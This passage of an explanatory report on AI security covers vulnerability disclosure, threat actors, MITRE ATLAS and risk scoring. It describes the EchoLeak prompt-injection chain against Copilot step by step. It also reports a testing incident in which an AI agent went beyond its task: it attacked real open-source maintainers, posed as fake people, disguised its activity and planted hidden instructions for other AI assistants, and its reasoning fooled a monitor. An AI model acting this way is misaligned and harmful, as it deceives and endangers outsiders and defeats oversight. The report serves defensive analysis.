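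The catalogue's totals cannot measure how common attacks on AI are, because if a company decides that jailbreaks are out of scope, even a thousand successful ones add nothing to the count. Similar cases have also been treated differently. The flaw in Proofpoint's filter got a CVE number, but when researchers found a way around Cylance's learned malware detector, CERT published a note and no CVE number was assigned.

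### What Microsoft fixed in EchoLeak

Some prompt injection flaws get an ordinary database entry. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in GCVE, another public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303. This flaw in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. The entry gives the affected versions, starting with 16.0, and the first safe ones, such as 17.6.5. An administrator can treat the flaw like any other bug, by checking the version and installing the update.

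EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is less tidy. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found it and Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025. The attack chained several steps:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message contained instructions for Copilot, but it was worded as if for the human reader, so Microsoft's injection detector did not recognise them.
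2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material and gave the model all of it.
3. The model followed the instructions and wrote an image link with confidential data in the address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but this one used a less common format that the filter missed.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved addresses, so the attacker sent the request through a Microsoft service that was on the approved list and would pass it on.

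Microsoft corrected the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it said that no customers had been affected.

The last two steps are the kind of vulnerability the clinics' administrator would recognise. Programmers can make a filter detect every link format, take a forwarding service off a list of approved addresses, and then read the code to confirm that this route is closed. The first two steps are different. A better detector will catch more hostile emails, but an attacker can reword them, and Copilot has to read email from outsiders to be useful.

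CVE-2025-32711 therefore refers to one route from an outsider's email to a leak, and Microsoft could truthfully mark it as fixed. The weakness, which MITRE lists as CWE-1427, is the model's failure to distinguish user-supplied input from the developer's instructions. That weakness remains, so Copilot can still be injected even though the CVE is closed. Another way of getting data out of Copilot would be a new vulnerability with a new number.

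Whether such a flaw gets a number depends partly on whose product it is in. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though the flaw was entirely on Microsoft's servers. Under OpenAI's policy, a similar flaw in ChatGPT generally would not get one. Keller describes seven ChatGPT issues that might let an attacker leak personal data as typical of flaws that don't get a number.

### Reporting a flaw that has no patch

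In ordinary software, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report a vulnerability privately, give the maker time to prepare a patch, and publish the details once users can protect themselves. Many flaws in models do not suit this process, but the attack on the final layer of OpenAI's models suited it well enough, because OpenAI and Google could restrict the feature that leaked information.

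One difficulty is deciding whether a report describes a flaw or an expected mistake. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use and even thousands of missed emails may only call for a routine update of the training data. A repeatable method of getting any email past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Some other failures are unacceptable even if they happen only once.

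Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability is partly a statistical question. Suppose a developer says that its model reveals confidential text in one conversation in a thousand. A researcher who finds three leaks in 2,000 varied conversations has learned nothing new, since the developer's figure predicts two. But if one prompt produces a leak in 30 of 100 attempts, the researcher has found a method that causes leaks at 300 times the stated rate. A useful report has to include the number of attempts as well as the successes, because screenshots of the three worst answers would make the two cases look the same. It also has to include the model's version and settings.

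Even a careful report may be impossible to check later. Most people use commercial models through an API. Cattell and colleagues note that these users often can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce a problem after the company has changed the model. The company can also dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is performing within its normal error rate, and outsiders may have no data to challenge that claim.

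Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel system, coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Developers would set out that intent and scope in a model card, a public document describing what a model is for, and an adjudication process would decide whether a report was valid. Accepted flaws would go into a catalogue modelled on CVE. The catalogue would include problems such as bias against a group of users, which may do serious harm without violating confidentiality, integrity or availability.

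The proposal supplies a written standard for judging an AI system's behaviour, which many systems lack. But the developer writes that standard, so the proposal would reward vagueness unless it set minimum requirements for model cards. If a company describes its model only as a general assistant that may make mistakes, almost nothing would count as a flaw. Making more precise commitments would expose the company to more reports.

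Shared flaws also make it hard to decide whom to tell. An injection that works on one company's model may also work on others, as Dziemian and colleagues found. If a researcher reports the attack to only one company, the others stay exposed, but publishing it also informs attackers. When a library that many suppliers use has a bug, CERT-style coordinators already contact those suppliers at once. This is harder for models because there is no public list of which products use which model, or a modified version of it.

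Academic custom also makes coordination harder. Machine learning researchers have usually published attacks without warning anyone, and Spring and colleagues predicted that this would clash with the habits of security staff. Academics who have to wait for a patch may lose credit for a discovery, and if no complete patch will ever exist, it is unclear how long they should wait.

A delay can still be useful even if the company cannot correct the model, because the company can use the time to remove a permission, limit what a tool can send out, or warn customers not to connect the model to confidential files. Keller similarly advises organisations to record AI flaws in their own registers, even when there is no CVE number, and to expect that some will need tighter permissions or monitoring because no patch will arrive. The register should list a flaw as open for as long as the model has it,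 and record separately which of the ways it could cause harm the organisation has blocked.

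## Who attacks AI systems, and when the system itself is the threat

The gang that extorted the dental clinics had a simple aim and used attack code that anyone could download. People who attack AI systems have more varied aims, and the attacks they can carry out depend mainly on what they know about the model and which parts of the system they can reach.

| Threat actor | Typical aim | Knowledge | Access |
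|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API user | Getting forbidden answers, copying the model, or amusement | Public documents and the model's replies | Queries |
| Partly informed outsider | Fraud, theft, or getting past a filter | The type of model, some of its data sources, or a similar model to practise on | Queries, and places the system reads, such as web pages or email |
| Insider | Money, revenge or politics | The design, the data and the controls | Some of the files, servers and training runs |
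| Supplier | Rarely hostile itself, but criminals may break into it or a government may put pressure on it | Everything about its own component | Data, software or a base model, before the buyer receives it |
| State | Spying, sabotage or technological advantage | Whatever it can buy, steal or work out | Any of the above |

A powerful attacker may need only the weakest kind of access in the table, that of an ordinary customer. In 2025 a hacking group known as GTG-1002, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used Claude to attack other organisations. It manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into scouting targets, testing credentials and extracting data. PCQuest reported that the group did not breach Anthropic's systems.

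Defenders therefore can't judge how capable an attacker is from the attacker's access alone. RAND's five security levels work well for the theft of weights because breaking into a well-guarded data centre takes money and skill. They work less well for attacks that use misleading text, which anyone can type.

### White-box and black-box attackers

A white-box attacker can see everything about a model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only query it. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, even if they understand little of what they can see.

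For evasion, white-box access mainly saves work. Suppose the target is a neural network that classifies small photographs made up of 3,072 colour values, and the attacker wants to know how changing each value would affect the loss. With the parameters, a single calculation gives all 3,072 slopes. Without them, the attacker can estimate each slope by nudging one value up and down by a small amount h:

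slope for value i ≈ [ℓ(value i raised by h) − ℓ(value i lowered by h)] / 2h

This takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for the whole picture. A ten-step attack needs new slopes at each step, so it takes 61,440 queries. The API also has to return probabilities, because a tiny change to one value seldom changes the label. Many attackers would do better to develop the attack on a similar open-weight model and hope that it also works on the target.

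Developers often test their defences against white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, even when they keep the parameters secret. This is sensible because the parameters can leak, and a defence that withstands a white-box attacker should also withstand one who knows less.

NIST (2025) uses these distinctions in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, known as AI 100-2. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of learning and the stage at which they happen, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities range from query access to control over the training set, the source code or the model itself. Slides by its lead author, Vassilev, list four goals:

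- availability breakdown, which disrupts access to the model
- integrity violations, which make its output wrong
- privacy compromise, which reveals something about the training data or parameters
- misuse, which gets around restrictions that the owner of a generative model has placed on its use

For example, someone who posts poisoned comments on websites is attacking the model's integrity during training. This attacker controls a small part of the training set and may know almost nothing about the model.

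The first three goals roughly match availability, integrity and confidentiality, but misuse matches none of these. If a customer gets a model to help with a burglary, the model's parameters are still secret and unaltered and the service is still running, but the burglary victim is harmed. The clinics did not face this threat because their patient records could not respond to requests for help with other crimes.

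The taxonomy also classifies attacks rather than attackers. A bored student and an intelligence service that post the same poisoned comments belong under the same entry, although only the intelligence service is likely to try again every day for a year.

### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

To learn how attackers behave, security teams usually consult ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. It divides their behaviour into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims, such as sending a deceptive email. ATLAS uses the same format for attacks on AI systems.

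CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* explains that two ATLAS tactics have no equivalent in ATT&CK. "AI Model Access" covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from using a public API to possessing its weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as crafting adversarial examples, training a substitute model to practise on, and building a backdoor. An attacker can do much of this on their own computer, where the victim's alarms cannot detect it.

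The May 2026 release of ATLAS contains 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 including sub-techniques. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The guide *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) records a rise in case studies from 33 in that version to 42 in February 2026. These figures measure how much people have documented, so the growth of about 50% in techniques over eight months doesn't mean that attacks have become 50% more common.

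A technique's inclusion in ATLAS also doesn't prove that criminals use it. In September 2025 MITRE began to label each technique with its maturity. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" that somebody has used it in a real incident. These labels are a better guide to which defences to buy first than the length of the list. MITRE is also writing software that re-enacts attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, so that defenders can find out which attacks work on their own systems. MITRE (2026) describes the project as unfinished.

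The October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In that breach, the attacker used AI as one of several tools against ordinary computers.

### What real attackers do

Much academic work on evasion assumes an attacker who calculates gradients, the slopes that training also uses. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) challenged this assumption in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, which includes three case studies from industry. In one, criminals used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, to get fake login pages past a commercial detector that examined pictures of web pages. According to the paper, this is why security staff had not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning.

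Surveys of practitioners from the same period had similar findings. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, some of whom had encountered attacks on deployed systems. A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks with how 271 practitioners used AI. All six attacks could apply to some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would rarely have.

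This evidence predates today's AI agents, which give attackers more to gain because they read emails from strangers and run commands. The methods are still mostly simple. The distillers that Anthropic accused in 2026 relied on fake accounts and huge numbers of ordinary prompts. Four hacking groups used Claude and DeepSeek's models in attacks between May and August 2026, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike, reported by WIRED and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). They often got past the models' safeguards by pretending that the work was authorised security testing, which doesn't require calculating gradients.

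The claim by Apruzzese and colleagues has therefore described what attackers do well, but it is a weaker guide to what they will do, because an attacker tends to use the easiest method that works. If developers block the simple methods, or if somebody releases a program that automates the mathematics, calculating gradients may become worth the effort.

The recent cases also mix two kinds of event. The distillers targeted the model itself, while the hacking groups used models to attack somebody else. A company can't use a count of "AI incidents" that combines the two to estimate how likely its own model is to be attacked. The 93 threats collected by Foundjem and colleagues partly combine them in this way.

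### A break-in at an AI company

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The intruders did not get model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

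The ordinary security model fits this case well, even though the attackers used AI and the victim develops it. The assets were business records. Outsiders got in through third-party software that Anthropic used and read the records without permission, so the loss was one of confidentiality. The analysis doesn't depend on how Claude works, and a company outside the AI industry with the same software could have suffered the same intrusion.

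The argument afterwards was also familiar. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. The dispute was partly about what Anthropic had authorised, which a company can write down in advance.

### What under-reporting does to the counts

Cathedral publicised its own break-in, which thieves rarely do. Public records of attacks on AI systems contain only the cases that somebody noticed and then chose to report. If N attacks happen, victims notice a share d of them and report a share r of those, the record contains

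R = N × d × r

Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 prompt injections and 1,000 thefts of model weights in a year. Victims notice 40 per cent of the injections but only 4 per cent of the thefts, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. They report a quarter of what they notice, so the record contains 100 injections and 10 thefts. Someone who relied on it would conclude that injections were ten times as common, and might divide the security budget accordingly. If victims noticed 8 per cent of thefts the next year, recorded thefts would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

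Under-reporting therefore distorts comparisons as well as totals. A dormant backdoor is probably the worst case, because the victim may have no reason to look for it until somebody uses it.

Even an organisation with full records of what happened, which few victims of an attack have, can miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. It later reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no further case of similar severity.

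### Harm without an attacker

Ordinary security standards count accidents such as power cuts as threats, but most documents on AI security leave them out. NIST's AI 100-2 covers "adversarial" machine learning, ATLAS describes adversaries, and ISO/IEC 27090 is organised around attacks. A practical reason for this is that other teams and standards usually deal with safety and reliability, but a learned system can fail badly without being attacked.

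Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied one such failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Given two new X-rays from these sources, one with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the higher score to the one with pneumonia 93.1 per cent of the time. On X-rays from Indiana University, which were not used in training, the figure fell to 81.5 per cent.

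The researchers also found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common among the Mount Sinai X-rays, so a network could lower its training loss by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, but this shortcut didn't help with X-rays from Indiana.

Passwords, encryption and signatures would not have helped, because every X-ray was genuine and everyone who handled it had permission. The useful control is to test the network on X-rays from the hospital that plans to use it. But training favours any pattern that predicts the label, and a similar weakness lies behind some adversarial examples. A fraudster could exploit this by adding a particular hospital's marks to an X-ray. If the security team looks only for attackers and the medical team looks only for accidents, each may assume that the other has tested for this weakness.

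### An AI system that attacked strangers

So far this report has treated the AI system as the target of an attack or as the part that failed. An AI system can also be the attacker, a possibility the clinics never had to consider with their patient records. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that an AI agent it was responsible for had attacked someone.

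UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions that AI agents took against real people and organisations during testing. AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well models can hack. It ran a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. Ordinary customers don't get either of these conditions. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they were not separate incidents.

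Bot Mutiny summarizes Anthropic's account of that run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the solution the testers had intended. Mythos 5 first tried approaches within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine might download malware from a particular project there. The project belonged to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

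Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and proposed a change containing malicious code to the project. It emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human user. When an outside developer ran some of its code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, it created another false identity to vouch for the change. According to UK AISI, it also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. A maintainer refused the change, but the agent was still arguing for it when it reached its token limit.

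One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

AISI discovered the behaviour when its general security monitoring detected the Tor traffic, and it shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of real-world harm. It accepted that its own choices, including the faulty instructions and the lack of an explicit ban on deceiving people, had partly enabled the behaviour. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

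### What the model took its targets to be

Mythos 5 often described the maintainers as simulated characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the attack looks like an honest factual mistake in an exercise whose purpose was hacking. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both doubt that explanation.

AISI's researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every sample (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

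Järviniemi and colleagues also collected the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. In one case, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have that file too. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they lack the information about the model's training that could confirm it.

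Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the test conditions and the nine runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had first said publicly that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test AI agents safely. By October, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

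Anthropic's experiments gave a slightly different result from AISI's. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of momentum. This would also explain why AISI's additions, made when the malicious code was ready to send, did so little. A warning may therefore be much more useful for control at the start of a task than halfway through.

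Neither investigation can establish what the model believed. In July Anthropic had concluded from Claude's written reasoning that it attacked real companies because it thought they were part of a simulation. The company later withdrew that claim and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Programs that monitor a model's reasoning can make the same mistake. In another Mythos 5 incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. When Anthropic tried such a monitor on that incident, the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real and raised no alarm.

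Other models do similar things in simulations. AISI tested eight models on 100 invented hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The newer Claude models scored 1 per cent or less. Their behaviour may have improved, but they were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their conduct, and AISI could not separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

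Such conduct also occurs outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The agent was running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

### Accident, attack or insider

These cases do not fit the usual division between deliberate attacks and accidents. Mythos 5 chose its steps, disguised its code and adapted when people objected, as a human attacker would. But AISI intended none of this, so from its point of view the incident was an accident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, classifies similar cases at Anthropic as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. This accurately describes how the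 models reached the internet but leaves out what they did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases to both a failure of operational security and the models' own behaviour.

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees such events mainly as failures of containment, which decades-old security practice can address. This is good advice for a defender's immediate decisions. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access in its tests and to watch them as they run, and neither measure requires knowing why Mythos 5 acted as it did. But an analyst will only think of containing a model after listing it as a possible source of harm, and a method that treats the model purely as an asset gives no reason to list it that way.

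The nearest familiar category is the insider, like the clinics' receptionist who looked up a neighbour's file. Mythos 5 fits this category in relation to AISI, because it had been given a computer, tools and an internet connection, and it never tried to break out of the isolated environment in which it ran. To the maintainers, it was an outsider with a new account and suspicious code, and the ordinary habit of reviewing strangers' code protected them. AISI lacked the usual controls on insiders, which are narrow permissions and somebody watching. An agent that obeys text injected by a stranger is a different case, because the stranger is the threat actor.

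The comparison is less helpful on motive. Employers who worry about insiders look for debts, grievances and divided loyalties. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in the four incidents in its own tests. The closest human equivalent is an employee who breaks the law to meet a sales target, and the remedy is similarly to stop setting targets that nobody can meet honestly. AISI now checks that its challenges can be solved in the intended way. A model might also have hidden aims of its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility as a threat, but judges it very unlikely that the company's current models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

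Deterrence hardly applies to AI models. A receptionist may leave a confidential file alone for fear of losing her job, but a model has no job, savings or freedom to lose, and its run will end anyway. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but this is closer to a repair than a punishment. A model may behave better when it appears to recognise a test, a little like an employee in front of the boss, but that gives its owner no assurance about how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Legal penalties can still deter the people and companies that use models.

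Identity causes the most practical trouble. An employee is one person whom the clinics can name, question and dismiss. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, but all 43 used the same parameters, so there was no separate model behind the nine to remove. Later agents also used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so activity on a single GitHub account could come from several runs. An operator needs separate credentials and logs for each run, and a way to stop every copy of a model at once.

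Copies of a model also weaken the rule that a second person must approve anything risky, one of the oldest controls on insiders. If two reviewers each miss one malicious change in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same changes, both will still miss one in ten. One Mythos 5 agent tried to get around the same rule by posing as several people who all liked the code, but it failed because someone else had to approve the change.

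## Turning the three parts into a risk score

An organisation that has identified its assets, vulnerabilities and threats still has to decide which problem to spend money on first. The usual method is to estimate the size of each risk and start with the largest. In its simplest form,

risk = likelihood × impact

The threat and the vulnerability together determine the likelihood, since somebody has to attempt an attack and the attempt has to work. The impact depends mainly on the asset's value. Suppose the dental clinics see a 20 per cent chance that criminals will attack their unpatched server this year, a 50 per cent chance that such an attack would succeed, and a loss of $2 million if the records leak. Their expected loss is

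0.2 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year

If the patch cuts the chance of success to 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $4,000, so the patch is worth installing even if it takes the server offline for a day.

Few organisations know these probabilities, so many use grades such as low, medium and high, and combine them in a grid. Grades are quicker to agree on, but two risks in the same box may differ tenfold. Expected loss can also obscure differences between risks, since a certain loss of $200,000 scores the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 million, though perhaps only the second could close the clinics.

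### Severity without risk

The score that security staff see most often measures the severity of a vulnerability, which is narrower than risk. It comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), run by the non-profit FIRST, which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, where 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. Its core is the base score, which reflects how hard the vulnerability is to exploit and how badly an attacker could damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that this score "Measures Severity, not Risk", and the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

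The base score describes the worst case, whatever system the software runs on. If the clinics have the same unpatched software on their patient server and on a disconnected training machine that holds invented patient records, both copies get the same score, although a break-in on the training machine would hardly matter.

Users can adjust the score for their own circumstances. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification provides "environmental" metrics for the importance of the affected system and the controls around it, and "threat" metrics for conditions that change over time. If nobody fills these in, the calculation uses worst-case values. NVD supplies only base metrics, and it has scored vulnerabilities as 10.0 when the maker published no details, so a 10.0 may reflect missing information rather than high severity.

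The US government can no longer keep up with even the work of scoring severity. Reports of new CVEs rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST (2026) announced in April that it would analyse only those that met certain priorities and would no longer routinely add its own severity score. It has always given priority to vulnerabilities on a government list of those already exploited by attackers, which means it considers threats that the base score leaves out.

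CVSS also has no input for a success rate. An attack on the missing length check in the clinics' server works every time someone sends the right message, whereas an attack on a learned system may work once in 35 attempts.

### How FRAME scores an attack

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a risk score built for learned systems. It covers many attacks, including poisoning, evasion, extraction and membership inference, and scores each from 0 to 10 for a given system and threat actor.

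Suppose the clinics use a learned filter to block hostile email, and want to score the risk of evasion by a fraudster who can send messages and see which get through. The clinics also scan paper letters and email them to staff, so the fraudster could mail a doctored letter instead. The inputs below are invented.

The clinics' technical staff answer 33 questions. Four ask about the system itself, such as the type of model and data. Eighteen ask about conditions that attacks depend on, such as how easily this fraudster could alter the training data or what feedback the model gives. Eleven ask how severe different harms would be. The program turns the answers about conditions and harm into numbers between 0 and 1. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, so that people with no training in attacks on machine learning can answer them.

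To score an attack's feasibility, the program looks up the relevant conditions in a prepared table and multiplies their scores together, separately for digital and physical versions of the attack. It then takes logarithms and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. For example, evasion might score 0.6 by email and 0.2 by post. Special rules eliminate impossible attacks, such as one that needs the model's parameters when the fraudster has no access to them.

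**Success rate.** The program looks up how often similar attacks worked in published experiments. If some experiments match both the attack and the system exactly, it uses only those. Otherwise it loosens the match in stages and gives closer matches more weight. If close matches succeeded 60 per cent of the time and have a weight of 2, and looser ones succeeded 30 per cent of the time and have a weight of 1, the estimate is

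(2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.5

Suppose that is the rate for email, and the rate for post is 0.25.

**Likelihood.** For each route, the program multiplies feasibility by success rate, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for email and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for post. It then combines them as if they were independent chances:

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.335

**Impact.** The clinics rate the harm from a hostile email getting through at 0.8, and the harm from the extra computation such emails may cause at 0.5. Here the paper contains a mistake. Its printed formula multiplies (1 − severity) for each kind of harm, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This number falls as severity rises, so a harmless attack would get the highest possible impact. The accompanying text describes the opposite, an impact that grows with the number and severity of the harms. Subtracting the product from one has that effect, and is presumably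 what the researchers intended:

1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

**The final score** is likelihood times impact times ten:

0.335 × 0.9 × 10 ≈ 3.0

The formula as printed would give 0.3. The program repeats the calculation for every attack, ranks the results, and prompts ChatGPT to describe how the top five attacks might happen at the clinics.

### Where the success rates come from

Shapira and colleagues collected success rates from papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. They had GPT-4o extract each attack's type, target and results, then checked 50 random records by hand. The average accuracy score was 0.8. That could mean small errors in most records or serious errors in a fifth of them, and the serious errors would distort the risk scores much more.

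The data are also lopsided. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications and cybersecurity for 21 per cent. Over 80 per cent of the attack records concern integrity, and only 4 per cent concern availability. Someone worried about evasion of an image classifier will therefore often get close matches, while someone who wants to know whether an attacker could overload a speech recogniser will get an equally precise-looking figure based on loosely related experiments. Researchers also seldom publish failed attacks, so the rates are probably too high on average.

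### Tests on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems. Three were used in e-commerce: one scored customer reviews, one ranked product photographs, and one judged how relevant products were to a search. The others were an email filter, a program that steers traffic in a mobile network, and one that directs a satellite's communication beams.

People who worked on each system completed the questionnaire and saw the top-ranked attacks. In every case, they agreed that these were the most serious. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and rated the accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10 on average.

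This is weak evidence, because both groups saw FRAME's answers before giving their own. It would be better to have the specialists rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's answers, and then compare the two lists. Comparing FRAME's list with attacks that later happened would be better still, though owners would need years of good records for that.

The scores for the real email filter show why agreement is not enough. The highest-scoring threat, at 7.48, was an attacker who keeps rewording a hostile email until it gets through, which is believable. But an attack that reconstructs private emails from the training data scored 6.222, even though the attacker could see only whether each test email was blocked or delivered. Each such query reveals at most one bit of information, so reconstructing even a short message would take a huge number of queries. The questionnaire had no question about the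 number of queries, and the specialists recommended adding one.

The scores are also less specific to each system than they appear. The same kind of evasion scored highest for five of the six systems, all except the program that steers mobile traffic. It scored 7.389 for the satellite system, exactly 7.48 for both the email filter and the photograph ranker, and exactly 5.984, which is four fifths of 7.48, for the other two e-commerce systems. The rescaling step may explain the identical scores. If evasion was the most feasible attack on each system, rescaling automatically set its feasibility to 1, so its scores could differ only through the published success rates and the owners' views on harm. In that case, the success rates did not distinguish the email filter from the photograph ranker.

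Rescaling also causes a practical problem. If the clinics made every attack ten times less feasible, the most feasible attack would still score 1. FRAME's scores can therefore rank the attacks on one system, but they are a poor way to compare two systems, or the same system before and after a general improvement in security. Shapira and colleagues suggest scoring each model in a larger product separately and merging the lists, which would involve comparing scores from different systems.

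Their method for updating a score after adversarial training has a different flaw, which is that it counts the attack's success rate twice. It multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate against the retrained model. Suppose adversarial training cuts the success rate of hostile emails against the clinics' filter from 0.5 to 0.3. Repeating the whole calculation with the new rate gives a score of 2.0, while their method gives 0.9. Clinics that relied on their method would think they had removed twice as much risk as they had.

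### What the number leaves out

A score of 3.0 does not mean that the clinics have a 30 per cent chance of being defrauded, because the feasibility part is a rescaled set of opinions, and multiplying it by a success rate does not make it a probability. Even if 0.335 were a probability, it would be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the clinics also need to know how many attempts to expect. Two attempts a year would then produce less than one success on average and 1,000 would produce 335, but the score would be 3.0 in both cases. The clinics can't get this number from published papers, because researchers tend to study interesting attacks, while real attackers mostly use the easiest ones.

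Attackers also adapt to defences. Suppose a fraudster can reword emails, which works 30 per cent of the time, or write from a supplier's hijacked account, which works 25 per cent of the time. The clinics spend their budget on defending against the first method and halve its success rate to 15 per cent. A fraudster who notices will switch to the second method, so the success rate falls by only 5 percentage points instead of 15. Accidents such as power cuts do not adapt to defences, which is one reason why formulas for accidents work less well for attacks.

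A new paper can raise a system's score even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose someone publishes an attack that matches the clinics' filter exactly and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. FRAME would replace the old estimate of 0.5 with 0.9, and the score would rise from 3.0 to 5.1. That is partly right, since fraudsters can read the paper too. But if the paper described an attack that succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, the score would drop to 1.0, although all the older attacks would work as well as before. An attacker would choose the best method available, so an average is the wrong way to summarise the attacks' success rates.

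### Products that share a model

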